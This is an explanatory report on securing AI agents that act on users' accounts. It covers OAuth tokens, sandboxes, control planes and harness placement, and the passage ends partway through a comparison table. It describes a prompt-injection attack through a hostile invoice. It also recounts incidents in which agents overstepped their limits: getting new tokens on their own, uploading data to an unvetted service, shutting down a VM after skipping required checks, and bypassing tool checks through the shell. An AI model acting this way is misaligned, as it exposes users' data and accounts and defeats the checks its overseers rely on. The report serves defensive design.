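# Security architecture for AI agents that act on third-party services

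## What happens when an AI agent acts on someone's account?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools until it completes or abandons a task. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, change a record or pay a bill. To do these things on an outside service, it needs access to someone's account. Agent security is largely about letting the agent use that access for its task and little else.

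OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, places agents somewhere between employees and conventional software. An employee who handles invoices notices an odd one and asks about it. Conventional software checks each invoice against fixed rules and stops when one falls outside them. An agent can interpret an invoice that fits no rule and carry on, at the speed of software. This ability makes agents attractive, but it is also why the limits on an agent have to hold when its judgment is bad.

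A bookkeeper at a small company might type one request to an assistant: "Find this month's supplier invoices in my mail, enter them in our accounting service, and reply to the suppliers to confirm."

### From the request to the service

The bookkeeper's request goes first to the harness, the program that calls the model in a loop. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, each with a short description and the inputs it takes. The model's answer is only text, so nothing in the mailbox or the ledger has changed yet. If the text contains a tool call, such as a mail search for "invoice", the harness passes the call on, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. Processing a dozen invoices may take a hundred such rounds.

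Many tools are thin wrappers around interfaces that services already offered to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

A click on a "pay" button specifies exactly what the user wants, but a bookkeeper's one-sentence instruction to an agent can leave open what to do with a duplicate bill or one from an unfamiliar company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, treats this as a basic difference between agents and older applications. The agent has to infer the limits of its authority from material such as a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction.

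Some of the invoices are spreadsheets in odd layouts, so the agent writes a short script to pull out the totals. In *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure*, an account of the systems at the web-agent company Browser Use, Cundric (2026) points out that an agent able to run arbitrary code can reach anything on its machine, including API keys, database passwords and internal services. Platforms therefore run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a small virtual machine. OpenAI stresses that a harness does not provide this isolation by itself. Platforms differ on whether the harness sits inside or outside the sandbox.

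*Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), written for the cloud company Vercel, explains why the parts of an agent system deserve different amounts of trust. Engineers build and deploy the harness like any other backend program, so a platform can trust it to the same degree. The agent is harder to reason about because its choices depend on whatever it has just read. The programs it writes are harder still, since they can do anything the programming language allows.

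The control plane is the part of the platform that starts executions, sets policy, holds credentials and decides on requests. An execution is one run of an agent for one user and one task (many sources call it a session). When the bookkeeper presses enter, the control plane starts an execution and records the user, agent, task, permissions, budget and expiry time as its execution context. When the agent later asks to add a bill to the ledger, the control plane can compare the request with this context. If it approves, a credential broker outside the sandbox attaches the real credential and the request goes out.

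The sources use "control plane" in several senses. The term comes from network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the routes. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* applies it to the cloud, where launching a server is a control-plane action and the running server belongs to the data plane. Microsoft (2026) uses the term for Agent 365, a product that lets a company's administrators observe, govern and secure all its agents. Cundric uses it for a proxy that holds every credential and that every request from the sandbox must pass through. The meaning used here is closest to Cundric's, but the control plane also starts executions and sets policy. Under the AWS definition, a component that continuously forwards live requests would probably belong to the data plane.

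The last part is the service, the third-party system on which the agent acts. The example has two, the mail provider and the accounting provider. Neither receives the bookkeeper's instruction, so each has to decide whether to allow a request based only on the request itself and the credential attached to it.

### What the bookkeeper has lent

Giving the assistant the password would be the simplest way to let it into the mailbox, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused when applications worked that way. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing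 the password. For example, a printing service can use it to fetch a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site.

OAuth has four roles. The user, or "resource owner", is whoever can grant access. That is the bookkeeper for the mailbox, and it may be a company administrator for the ledger. The application, or "client", is the software that requests access, and South puts agents in this role. The authorization server asks for the user's approval and issues credentials to the application. The service, or "resource server", holds the mail or the accounts and accepts those credentials. The same provider often runs both servers, but their jobs are separate.

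When the bookkeeper approves the assistant, her approval creates a grant, a record of her consent for the application to use certain permissions. (The OAuth documents use "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that represents her approval and that the application exchanges for a token.) Based on the grant, the authorization server issues an access token, a short-lived credential that the service accepts as proof of the grant. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it. The server may also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and which the application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The application sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the service.

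Scopes limit what an access token can do. Each scope is a named permission, such as permission to read mail. In the scope check, the service tests whether a token's scopes cover the requested operation, so a read-only token cannot send a reply. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of a successor standard, defines no scope values and leaves them to each authorization server or to extensions of the standard. The bookkeeper can therefore grant only the permissions her mail provider offers. If the narrowest is "read mail", she cannot give the assistant access to her invoices without giving it access to the rest of her correspondence.

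The other limit is the audience, the service for which the authorization server issued the token. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, distinguish the scope, which is what access the application requests, from the audience, which is where it will use that access. If a token's only audience is the mail service, the mail provider cannot use it on the ledger. A token with two audiences lacks that protection, since either service could present it to the other.

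This arrangement has a weakness that agents make worse. In OAuth, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, the authorization server can evaluate policy once, when it creates the token, and the service afterwards only has to validate the token. This is a sensible way to save work when a printing service fetches photos. But an agent decides what to do after the token is created, so the token doesn't show whether the bookkeeper asked for this particular bill.

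### A hostile invoice

Suppose an attacker sends one of the invoices. It looks ordinary, but in text too pale for a person to notice, the attacker has written that the supplier has a new bank account and that the assistant should update the record and send over last quarter's invoices for checking. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker needs only an email address to do this, not access to the assistant.

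The model may ignore the text, but nothing in its construction obliges it to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older one in databases, where attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Programmers solved that by sending commands and data separately, so that the database could not execute data as commands. A language model receives the bookkeeper's request and the invoice as one run of text, without that separation, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from it.

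Developers can train models to prioritize their real instructions, they can mark outside material as data, or they can scan it for suspicious phrases. David C regards the first two as ways to make an attack harder. He thinks less of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. On this view, prompt injection may never get a clean fix like the one databases got for SQL injection, and designers should assume that some attacks will succeed.

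### The confused deputy

The attacker in this story has no access to the ledger, but the assistant does. In computer security, a program is called a confused deputy when someone who lacks the authority to do something gets the program to use its own authority on their behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, took the term from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

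Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in that directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered that. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

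No check failed, because the user was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in the directory. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reason to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

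Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

The bookkeeper's assistant has the same problem as the compiler, but in a worse form. The compiler at least distinguished the statistics file from the user's output file, whereas a model that reads a hostile invoice may confuse the invoice's instructions with the bookkeeper's. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can do with fixed, non-AI safeguards. He also cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule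 is good, but the invoice assistant cannot follow it strictly, because suppliers have no right to write in the ledger and an assistant limited to their privileges could not enter their bills.

### What can go wrong

OpenAI lists eight classes of attack and failure for companies to test, including prompt injection, compromised integrations, poisoned memory and runaway execution. Several of these are causes of harm, and most of the eight lead to one of four harms to the people whose accounts the agent uses.

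**A credential is stolen.** Ubl and Arora describe an agent that reads a log file to find a fault. Text planted in the log leads it to write and run a script that sends the machine's keys to an outside server. The attack works because the agent, the script and the keys all share one level of access. A thief who stole the bookkeeper's bearer token could use it from any computer until it expired or someone revoked it. A thief who had her refresh token and could impersonate the application could keep getting new bearer tokens. In either case, the damage can continue long after the execution has ended. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents the theft, though code in the sandbox can still misuse them through the broker while it runs.

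**The assistant sends data out.** The assistant may read the mailbox and write to suppliers, so it can put one supplier's prices in a reply to another. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) insist that permission to read a document be decided separately from permission to transmit it. Scopes for reading and for sending do not specify whether the assistant may send what it has read. Revoking the assistant's token afterwards does not undo a disclosure.

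**A valid permission can allow a harmful act.** If the accounting service's scope covers changes to supplier records, it also covers the change of bank account requested in the hostile invoice. The token is genuine and was issued for that service, and the scope check passes. This can also happen without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

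**One user can use another's authority.** If a company connects a shared assistant through the finance director's account, a junior clerk who cannot open the payroll can get at it by asking the assistant. On a platform with many customers, the same fault exposes one company's books to another. Ubl and Arora warn in particular against a tool that accepts a customer number from the agent, since injected text can change the number. They would give the agent a tool already tied to one customer's data. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the compiler, because the agent cannot name an account that nobody has given it.

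## Why separate the running agent from the system that governs it?

The simplest agent platform puts the harness, the credentials, the rules on what the agent may do, and the code the model writes on one machine. Coding assistants began this way, usually with a developer at the keyboard to notice trouble. In August 2026 Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.*, in which engineering manager Sanchit Mehta describes what happened when a Microsoft team used the same layout for Azure SRE Agent. This agent investigates faults in companies' cloud systems and can act on what it finds with nobody watching. In the first design, its harness also enforced policy and fetched credentials, which is the control plane's work.

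Suppose the engineers of such a platform add a check that inspects each command before it runs and refuses the dangerous ones. The check is a program stored on the machine where the agent runs commands, so an agent that can open files can read it and see what it looks for. The agent may also be able to edit the check, stop it, or get a blocked command's result in a way the check does not cover. A better-written check in the same place would have the same weakness, so Microsoft concludes that a rule holds only if something the agent cannot reach enforces it.

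A conventional program could in principle do all this too, but it normally stops or reports an error when something refuses its request. An agent receives the refusal as another tool result, and its model often responds by trying another way to complete the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact.

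### Four incidents with no attacker

The Azure team traced its redesign to four incidents. In one, during an early test, the agent was preparing a code change for GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, when its short-lived access token expired. The harness was supposed to supply credentials and decide how much authority they carried, but the agent started its own login, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new access and refresh tokens for later use. The software that issued credentials sat on a file system the agent could read, with no boundary between them.

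In another case, the agent was trying to read a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the image and got the text back. The image was only test data, but the agent could have sent a customer's screenshot to the same unvetted company. The prompt told the agent not to send data out, but no control between its machine and the internet blocked the upload.

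While investigating a fault for a customer, an agent found a credential that someone had left in the customer's code. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. The note was sensible, but the secret was now in two more places where nobody replacing old credentials would think to look. Its platform lacked a filter between what tools return and what the model reads. A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent had to read the code to do its job.

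In the last incident, the agent had instructions to run five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing its hardware. The logging service failed when the agent had finished only three. The agent should have stopped and asked for help, but the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, and it shut the machine down. It had the authority to do so, and the approval policy did not cover the route it took. The platform had no check outside the agent to confirm that all five results existed before the shutdown.

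Microsoft chose these incidents to explain a redesign and doesn't say how many executions went well, so they show what can happen but not how often. Moving the agent's code to a separate machine, away from the harness's files and with no open route to the internet, would have prevented the first two. In the other two, the agent used access it was meant to have, so preventing them requires a control plane that examines tool results and the evidence for an action.

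In the GitHub case, the researcher could have refused to complete the login, but in the other three cases the platform relied on the model's judgment. An attacker who can plant text where the agent will read it could try to cause the same outcomes. The machine that runs a command cannot distinguish one the model produced by mistake from one caused by an injection.

### What a working check requires

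Operating systems have had to contain untrusted programs for decades. In 1972 the security researcher James Anderson set out three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that decides whether a program may use a file or other resource. Every access must go through it, the programs it governs must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough to verify.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to agents and finds that rules written in a prompt meet none of the three requirements. A model can produce a forbidden tool call whatever its prompt says. A hostile invoice reaches the model in the same text as the rules and can contradict them. And nobody can verify by examining a model that it will always follow a given rule.

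Li and colleagues also ran thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found access checks in individual tools, whereas an operating system would apply them to the whole process. When the file tool refused to write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the command shell. Agents started by another agent inherited its permissions, and a model that reviewed permissions received text that the agent controlled. The experiments tested whether each boundary held, so they don't measure how often real attacks succeed.

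Microsoft found and closed a similar gap in its own enforcement layers, where an action blocked through one tool was still available through another channel that skipped the checks. Putting a check outside the agent protects the check from tampering, which is Anderson's second requirement, but it meets the first only if every route to the service passes through the check.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and puts all enforcement outside it. An external monitor tracks messages, tool calls, results and the source of each piece of data, so that a rule can block certain flows of data to outside destinations. Similarly, NVIDIA says that OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents, applies policies at the system level, where the agent cannot override them.

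### Why narrow tokens are not enough

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first version of Managed Agents, the company's service for running customers' agents, ran code written by Claude in the same container (a lightweight isolated environment) as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. Anthropic considered limiting the tokens to very few permissions, which may seem to make it less important to keep them out of the agent's reach.

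Narrower tokens would have limited the damage. But engineers can't know that a token is narrow enough unless they foresee everything the model could do with it, and Anthropic did not want to rely on such predictions while its models kept improving. Instead, it put the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

Anthropic had already seen one assumption about its models go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers had the harness clear the context and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early in the same harness, so the resets were unnecessary. Underestimating the model was harmless here because it only left an unneeded feature in place. But if engineers underestimate what a model can do with a limited access token, they may find out only from a security incident.

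The GitHub incident supports Anthropic's reasoning. The agent's token had expired and permitted nothing, so the agent got another. Narrow scopes and short lifetimes, both of which Microsoft uses, limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but they do not constrain an agent that can obtain a different one.

### Could better models, prompts and approval be enough?

Separation takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

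A check outside the agent also has limited information. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide as soon as the agent proposes it, but whether the user authorized the action often depends on her intent and on where the data came from. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor on the agent's host machine, concedes that the monitor can only approximate the data's origin and that nobody can specify the intent in advance. An allow-or-refuse monitor must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work or towards letting attacks through. For instance, when a supplier's bank details change, the ledger receives the same kind of update whether the supplier or a fraudster asked for it. *Kairos* suggests holding some actions back and deciding on them later, but this does not work when the agent needs the result at once.

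A model that has read the whole conversation is better placed to judge intent. The best evidence for relying on such a model comes from tests of auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without the classifier or any permission prompts, an average of 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 5.83% with an automatic reviewer and 19.03% without one. In this test, the choice of model made more difference than whether a reviewer was used.

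These numbers are impressive, but Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and the attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better. A 0.09% success rate also means that about one attack in 1,100 succeeds, and an attacker can easily send another thousand emails.

More importantly, resistance to injection does not address the Azure incidents, because none of them involved an injection. Anthropic describes a similar case among its own staff. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

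Human approval is a weak safeguard when people have to give it constantly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers with something to lose may be more careful.

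People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though they may reject some for reasons other than safety. But Microsoft points out that if a person approves only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. Human involvement also didn't prevent the GitHub incident, in which a person completed the login.

Careful prompts also fail, often without anyone noticing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service. The agents' instructions included the airline's policy, but some of their tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbade. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final booking records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

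Reddy and colleagues then added four fixed checks that compared each proposed change with the booking records before allowing it. With the small model, the share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably break fewer rules. One check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, produced nearly all of the small model's gain. Another had a precision of 5%, so almost all of its refusals were false alarms.

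The evidence for auto mode partly supports separation, because a classifier separate from the agent checks the agent's actions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a model can do this checking. A model can weigh the user's intent, which a fixed rule cannot, but it also makes mistakes. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

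Microsoft expects better models to make mistakes less often and to let agents take more actions without a person involved, but it does not expect them to reduce the damage from the mistakes that remain. That damage depends on what the agent's machine can reach and whose credentials it can use, and both stay the same when the model is replaced.

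## Where do real platforms put the boundary?

Companies that run agents for customers mostly agree that credentials and policy belong outside the sandbox, but they disagree about where to put the harness. Some keep it on the trusted side, so the sandbox holds only the code the model writes and the files that code works on. Others put it in the sandbox too and trust nothing that runs there.

Two blog posts in February 2026 named the two options. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, calls them "sandbox as tool" and "agent in sandbox", while Cundric calls them isolating the tool and isolating the agent. By July, according to Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026), mature projects were moving their harnesses outside the sandbox, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp had all released platforms that do this. Rivet makes software for running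 harnesses outside sandboxes, so it stands to gain from the trend. Browser Use instead put its harness inside the sandbox, and NVIDIA argues that other companies should do the same.

### Browser Use puts the whole agent inside

Browser Use's first agents could only operate a web browser. When the company let them run Python and shell commands, it put that code in a sandbox and left the harness on the same backend as its public API. Cundric's complaints about this layout concerned reliability and performance rather than security. Every new release of the backend killed all the running agents, and an agent that used a lot of memory slowed the API down. Browser Use responded by moving the harness into the sandbox, though a separate backend for the harness might have solved these problems.

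In the resulting design, each execution gets its own micro-VM, a small virtual machine that starts in under a second. The machine receives a session token, a session identifier and the address of the control plane. Before any of the model's code runs, the startup program copies these values into its own memory, deletes them from the machine's environment and gives up its administrator rights. The token works only from the sandbox's private network, so it is of little use to a thief.

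Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant ran on this platform. To get the model's next step, the harness sends the control plane the new messages and the session token. The control plane checks that the execution is still active, adds the earlier conversation from its database and forwards everything to the model provider with the real API key. It also tracks the cost and enforces a cap. Because the conversation is in the database, a new machine can replace a failed one and continue from the same point.

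For files, the control plane authorizes every transfer but doesn't carry the contents. When the agent saves a spreadsheet of invoice totals, the sandbox sends the file's path to the control plane and gets back a presigned URL, a web address whose signature permits the upload of that file. The sandbox then uploads the spreadsheet directly to Amazon's S3 storage. Downloads work the same way.

Six months later, Browser Use had moved its sandboxes to AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. According to Cundric's *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, the micro-VM now stores only the control plane's address and receives the token and identifier with each request. Each execution also has a 1 GB workspace that persists after the machine stops. The machine stops after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. AgentCore wipes the workspace after 14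 idle days or when Browser Use updates the runtime, and the control plane can then supply what the agent needs to resume.

The network rules became looser. A sandbox can now open encrypted web connections to public addresses, which it needs for remote browsers and presigned URLs. Cundric still describes the control plane as "the only way the agent can talk to anything outside its VM", but the new rules let data bypass it. A compromised agent could send a customer's file directly to a public website. The real API keys never leave the control plane.

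The claim that the machine has no credentials of its own is also slightly wrong. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in one of these micro-VMs can obtain the credentials of the machine's execution role, the identity it uses on Amazon's cloud. Browser Use's role can only fetch the machine's software image and write logs, so a thief would gain little from those credentials.

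### The case for keeping the harness outside

Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, points out that when the whole agent runs in the sandbox, no part of it can have more privileges than its shell tool. If the harness can search the web from the sandbox, so can every script the model writes. Browser Use's control plane has a version of this problem. It can match a request to an execution, but it has little to distinguish the harness's requests from those of a script on the same machine.

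A harness on the trusted side can give its tools different privileges. The bookkeeper's assistant needs a tool that adds bills to the ledger, while the script that pulls totals from a spreadsheet needs only the spreadsheet. The harness can run the ledger tool on the backend, where the script can't call it.

Anthropic chose this layout for Managed Agents, which it described in April 2026. The credentials in the original shared container were one problem. Another was that a container failure also lost the session. When a session hung, engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container. To find out, they had to open a shell on a machine that often held a user's data. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

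The redesign separates the harness, the sandbox and the session log, which is an append-only record of everything that has happened. The harness now treats the sandbox as one more tool. It calls `execute` with a tool's name and input, and gets back a string. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the error to Claude as the tool's result. If Claude retries, a call to `provision` creates a new sandbox.

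The harness is replaceable too. It writes each event to the session log with `emitEvent`. If it crashes, the platform starts another with `wake`, and the new harness fetches the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event. If an assistant's harness crashed after the seventh invoice, the new one could start on the eighth. If it crashed after adding a bill to the ledger but before logging the event, the new harness would have to check the ledger to avoid adding the bill twice.

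This change also made the agents faster. Previously, every session waited for a sandbox container to start, even if Claude never used it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that Claude now starts reasoning while the sandbox is being prepared, and that sessions which run no tools skip the sandbox entirely. The median time to first token, the wait before the first piece of Claude's response, fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. These reductions are given only as percentages, so we can't tell how many seconds a user saves.

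OpenAI recommends a similar split. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advises developers to plan for prompt injection and attempts to steal data, and to keep credentials away from the code the model writes, though *Sandbox Agents* says a harness inside the sandbox can be "convenient for prototypes". In OpenAI's layout, the harness can hold the credentials, approvals and audit logs. Anthropic keeps credentials out of the harness too and has a separate proxy attach them, so a flaw in the harness would expose less.

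The Azure SRE Agent team also moved model-written code and tools into a micro-VM for each agent. The reasoning loop stayed in a trusted runtime, which connects to the micro-VM through a narrow interface. The agent can still install packages and start programs freely inside the micro-VM. But the components that set its policy, supply its tools and obtain credentials do not share a file system with the micro-VM, so the agent can no longer read their code as it did in the GitHub incident.

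### NVIDIA's case for putting it inside

The argument for an outside harness depends on the harness being trustworthy, which Ubl and Arora assume. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* disagrees, because companies increasingly choose their harness separately from the system that runs it. Some harnesses, such as DeepSeek Harness, also let users replace core behaviour with plugins, which makes them a poor place to enforce rules.

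NVIDIA wants the boundary to exist before the harness starts. If the sandbox were only a tool, a faulty harness could act without using it, and NVIDIA considers a control ineffective if the agent can decline to use it. Instead, a program that coordinates agents uses NVIDIA's OpenShell software to create a sandbox with a policy already in force. The harness then starts inside it, along with its plugins and tools. Any agent the harness launches gets its own sandbox, with limits it can't exceed. Red Hat nests the layers in the same order because it does not trust the agent runtime either.

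NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a gateway, the control plane, that stores policies and starts sandboxes. In each sandbox, a supervisor program starts first, fetches the policy and launches the agent as a process with restricted rights. When the agent opens a connection, a proxy in the sandbox identifies the program that made it and checks with a policy engine whether that program may use that destination and port. For some web services, NVIDIA says the proxy also checks each request's method and path.

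This partly answers Campos's objection. A policy can let the harness reach an address while blocking a separate program written by the model from reaching it. This would not help if both ran under the same Python interpreter, because the proxy would identify them as the same program.

The weakness of OpenShell's layout is that the supervisor runs in the same sandbox as the agent it restrains. The gateway gives the supervisor credentials to attach to approved requests. The agent can't normally reach the supervisor, but if it escaped its process restrictions, it might gain those credentials. Browser Use avoids this by attaching its real API keys to requests on another machine.

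Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which harness a platform runs. A company that writes its own harness, allows no plugins and controls every tool can reasonably trust it like other backend software, but a platform that runs whatever harness its customers choose can't. Tools need care even when the harness is well built. Rivet argues that a harness outside the sandbox is safe because the agent can't run code or touch files on the harness's machine, but this stops being true if someone adds a tool that does either. On Managed Agents, a customer's custom tools run in the customer's own application. Pluto Security, which tested the platform from inside the sandbox, notes that the sandbox's protections don't apply there.

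### Central policy, local enforcement

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose a design that neither trusts the harness nor depends on how it works. They borrow from Ethane, a 2007 network design in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches enforced them. In their version, a control plane writes the policy and sends it to sidecars. A sidecar is a separate component that runs beside an agent and intercepts each external action before it happens. Their control plane takes no part in individual decisions.

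The sidecar sends clear-cut requests to fixed rules and the rest to a slower check that considers the task, the data and the user's intent. A rule could decide whether the bookkeeper's assistant may call the ledger at all. A reply that quotes one supplier's prices to another would need the slower check. Either way, the sidecar can allow the action, refuse it, remove part of the data or ask a person.

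Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could mislead the slower check by manipulating the context the agent supplies. The sidecar examines only what the agent sends, so a hostile invoice would still reach the model. The proposal is a reference design with no measurements. Of these platforms, OpenShell is the closest to a working version of that design, because it has a central gateway and local supervisors.

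### How the layouts compare

Ubl and Arora rank four architectures from least to most secure:

1. The agent, its credentials and the code it generates all share one environment.
2. A proxy outside that environment attaches credentials to outgoing requests, but the agent and its code still run together.
3. The harness and the generated code run on separate machines, and the code has no access to the harness's credentials.
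4. The machines are separate and a proxy attaches any credentials the generated code needs.

They also reject a shared sandbox for the harness and the generated code as insufficient. A shared sandbox protects the company's other systems, but the code can still steal the harness's credentials or misuse them through a proxy.

The original Azure and Managed Agents layouts ran generated code next to credentials, which is the basic fault of the lowest-ranked architecture. Both redesigns are close to the top-ranked one. Browser Use is harder to rank because it uses the shared sandbox that Ubl and Arora reject, but its harness has no real API keys for the code to steal. The code can still misuse the control plane while it runs, just as code in the top-ranked architecture can misuse the proxy. Browser Use's main disadvantage, which Campos identified, is that its harness can't safely have privileges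 the generated code lacks.

Vercel sells the sandbox and the proxy that the top-ranked architecture uses, so the ranking favors its products. The reasoning is still sound, and Anthropic and Microsoft adopted similar layouts after problems with their earlier ones.

### Virtual machines and containers

All of these layouts assume that code can't break out of the sandbox, and how safe this assumption is depends partly on the kind of sandbox. Containers on one host share its kernel, the core program of the operating system, which controls memory, files and network access. The kernel also keeps each container's programs and files apart from the others', so a flaw in it may let code in one container reach the host or its other containers.

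A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features help separate it from the host. Code that takes over this kernel still has to get through the layer that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Microsoft chose micro-VMs for Azure SRE Agent for this reason, and because they start quickly enough for interactive use. AWS also gives each AgentCore session its own micro-VM. When the session ends, AWS terminates the micro-VM and clears its memory.

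Managed Agents takes a middle approach. According to Pluto Security, its sandbox is a container protected by gVisor, software that intercepts the container's requests to the kernel. The agent has administrator rights inside the container, but gVisor is the intended boundary, and Pluto judged the isolation strong.

Customers of the same product can get different kinds of isolation. OpenShell can use Docker or Podman containers, Kubernetes, or virtual machines. AgentCore also has an option that runs several agents on one server in the customer's account, and AWS warns that these agents share a file system and are not isolated from each other.

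### Outbound network rules

Even a perfect virtual machine would not have stopped the Azure agent's screenshot upload, because the network allowed it. In the redesigned system, Microsoft blocks outbound connections by default at a boundary the model can't change, so the same upload would fail if the agent attempted it.

A list of approved destinations doesn't stop a thief from sending stolen data to a destination on the list. An agent that works on code, for example, needs access to GitHub, which could also receive the data. Microsoft therefore considers such lists insufficient and also keeps real credentials out of the sandbox. The bookkeeper's assistant has the same problem with mail, because the provider that delivers its confirmations would also deliver a supplier's prices to a stranger.

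Pluto Security found three independent network controls in Managed Agents. The sandbox can't look up arbitrary internet addresses, a firewall blocks direct connections, and a proxy checks a token on every request and applies the customer's list of allowed hosts. Pluto's attempts to get around these controls all failed. But the allowed-host list applies only if the customer turns on limited networking. As of April 2026, internet access was unrestricted by default, and the limited setting could still permit some of Anthropic's own hosts that the customer had not listed.

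Microsoft's descriptions of Azure SRE Agent also differ. In its engineering account, Microsoft describes connections as blocked by default, but in its product documentation it states that the agent can reach any endpoint on the internet by default. Customers can route the agent's traffic through their own Azure network and apply their own rules there. The two descriptions may cover different versions or parts of the product, and a customer would have to test a deployment to find out which applies.

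### What a compromised sandbox can reach

The table covers an attacker who controls everything in the sandbox but has not broken out of it. The Managed Agents entry comes from Pluto Security's testing, and the other entries follow from the published designs.

| Design | Where the harness runs | What the attacker can reach | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on one machine, as in the first Azure design | Inside | The harness, its credentials and any destination the network allows | Only systems that neither the credentials nor the network can reach |
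| Browser Use, February 2026 | Inside | The execution's files, and model calls up to the cost cap | Real API keys and other executions |
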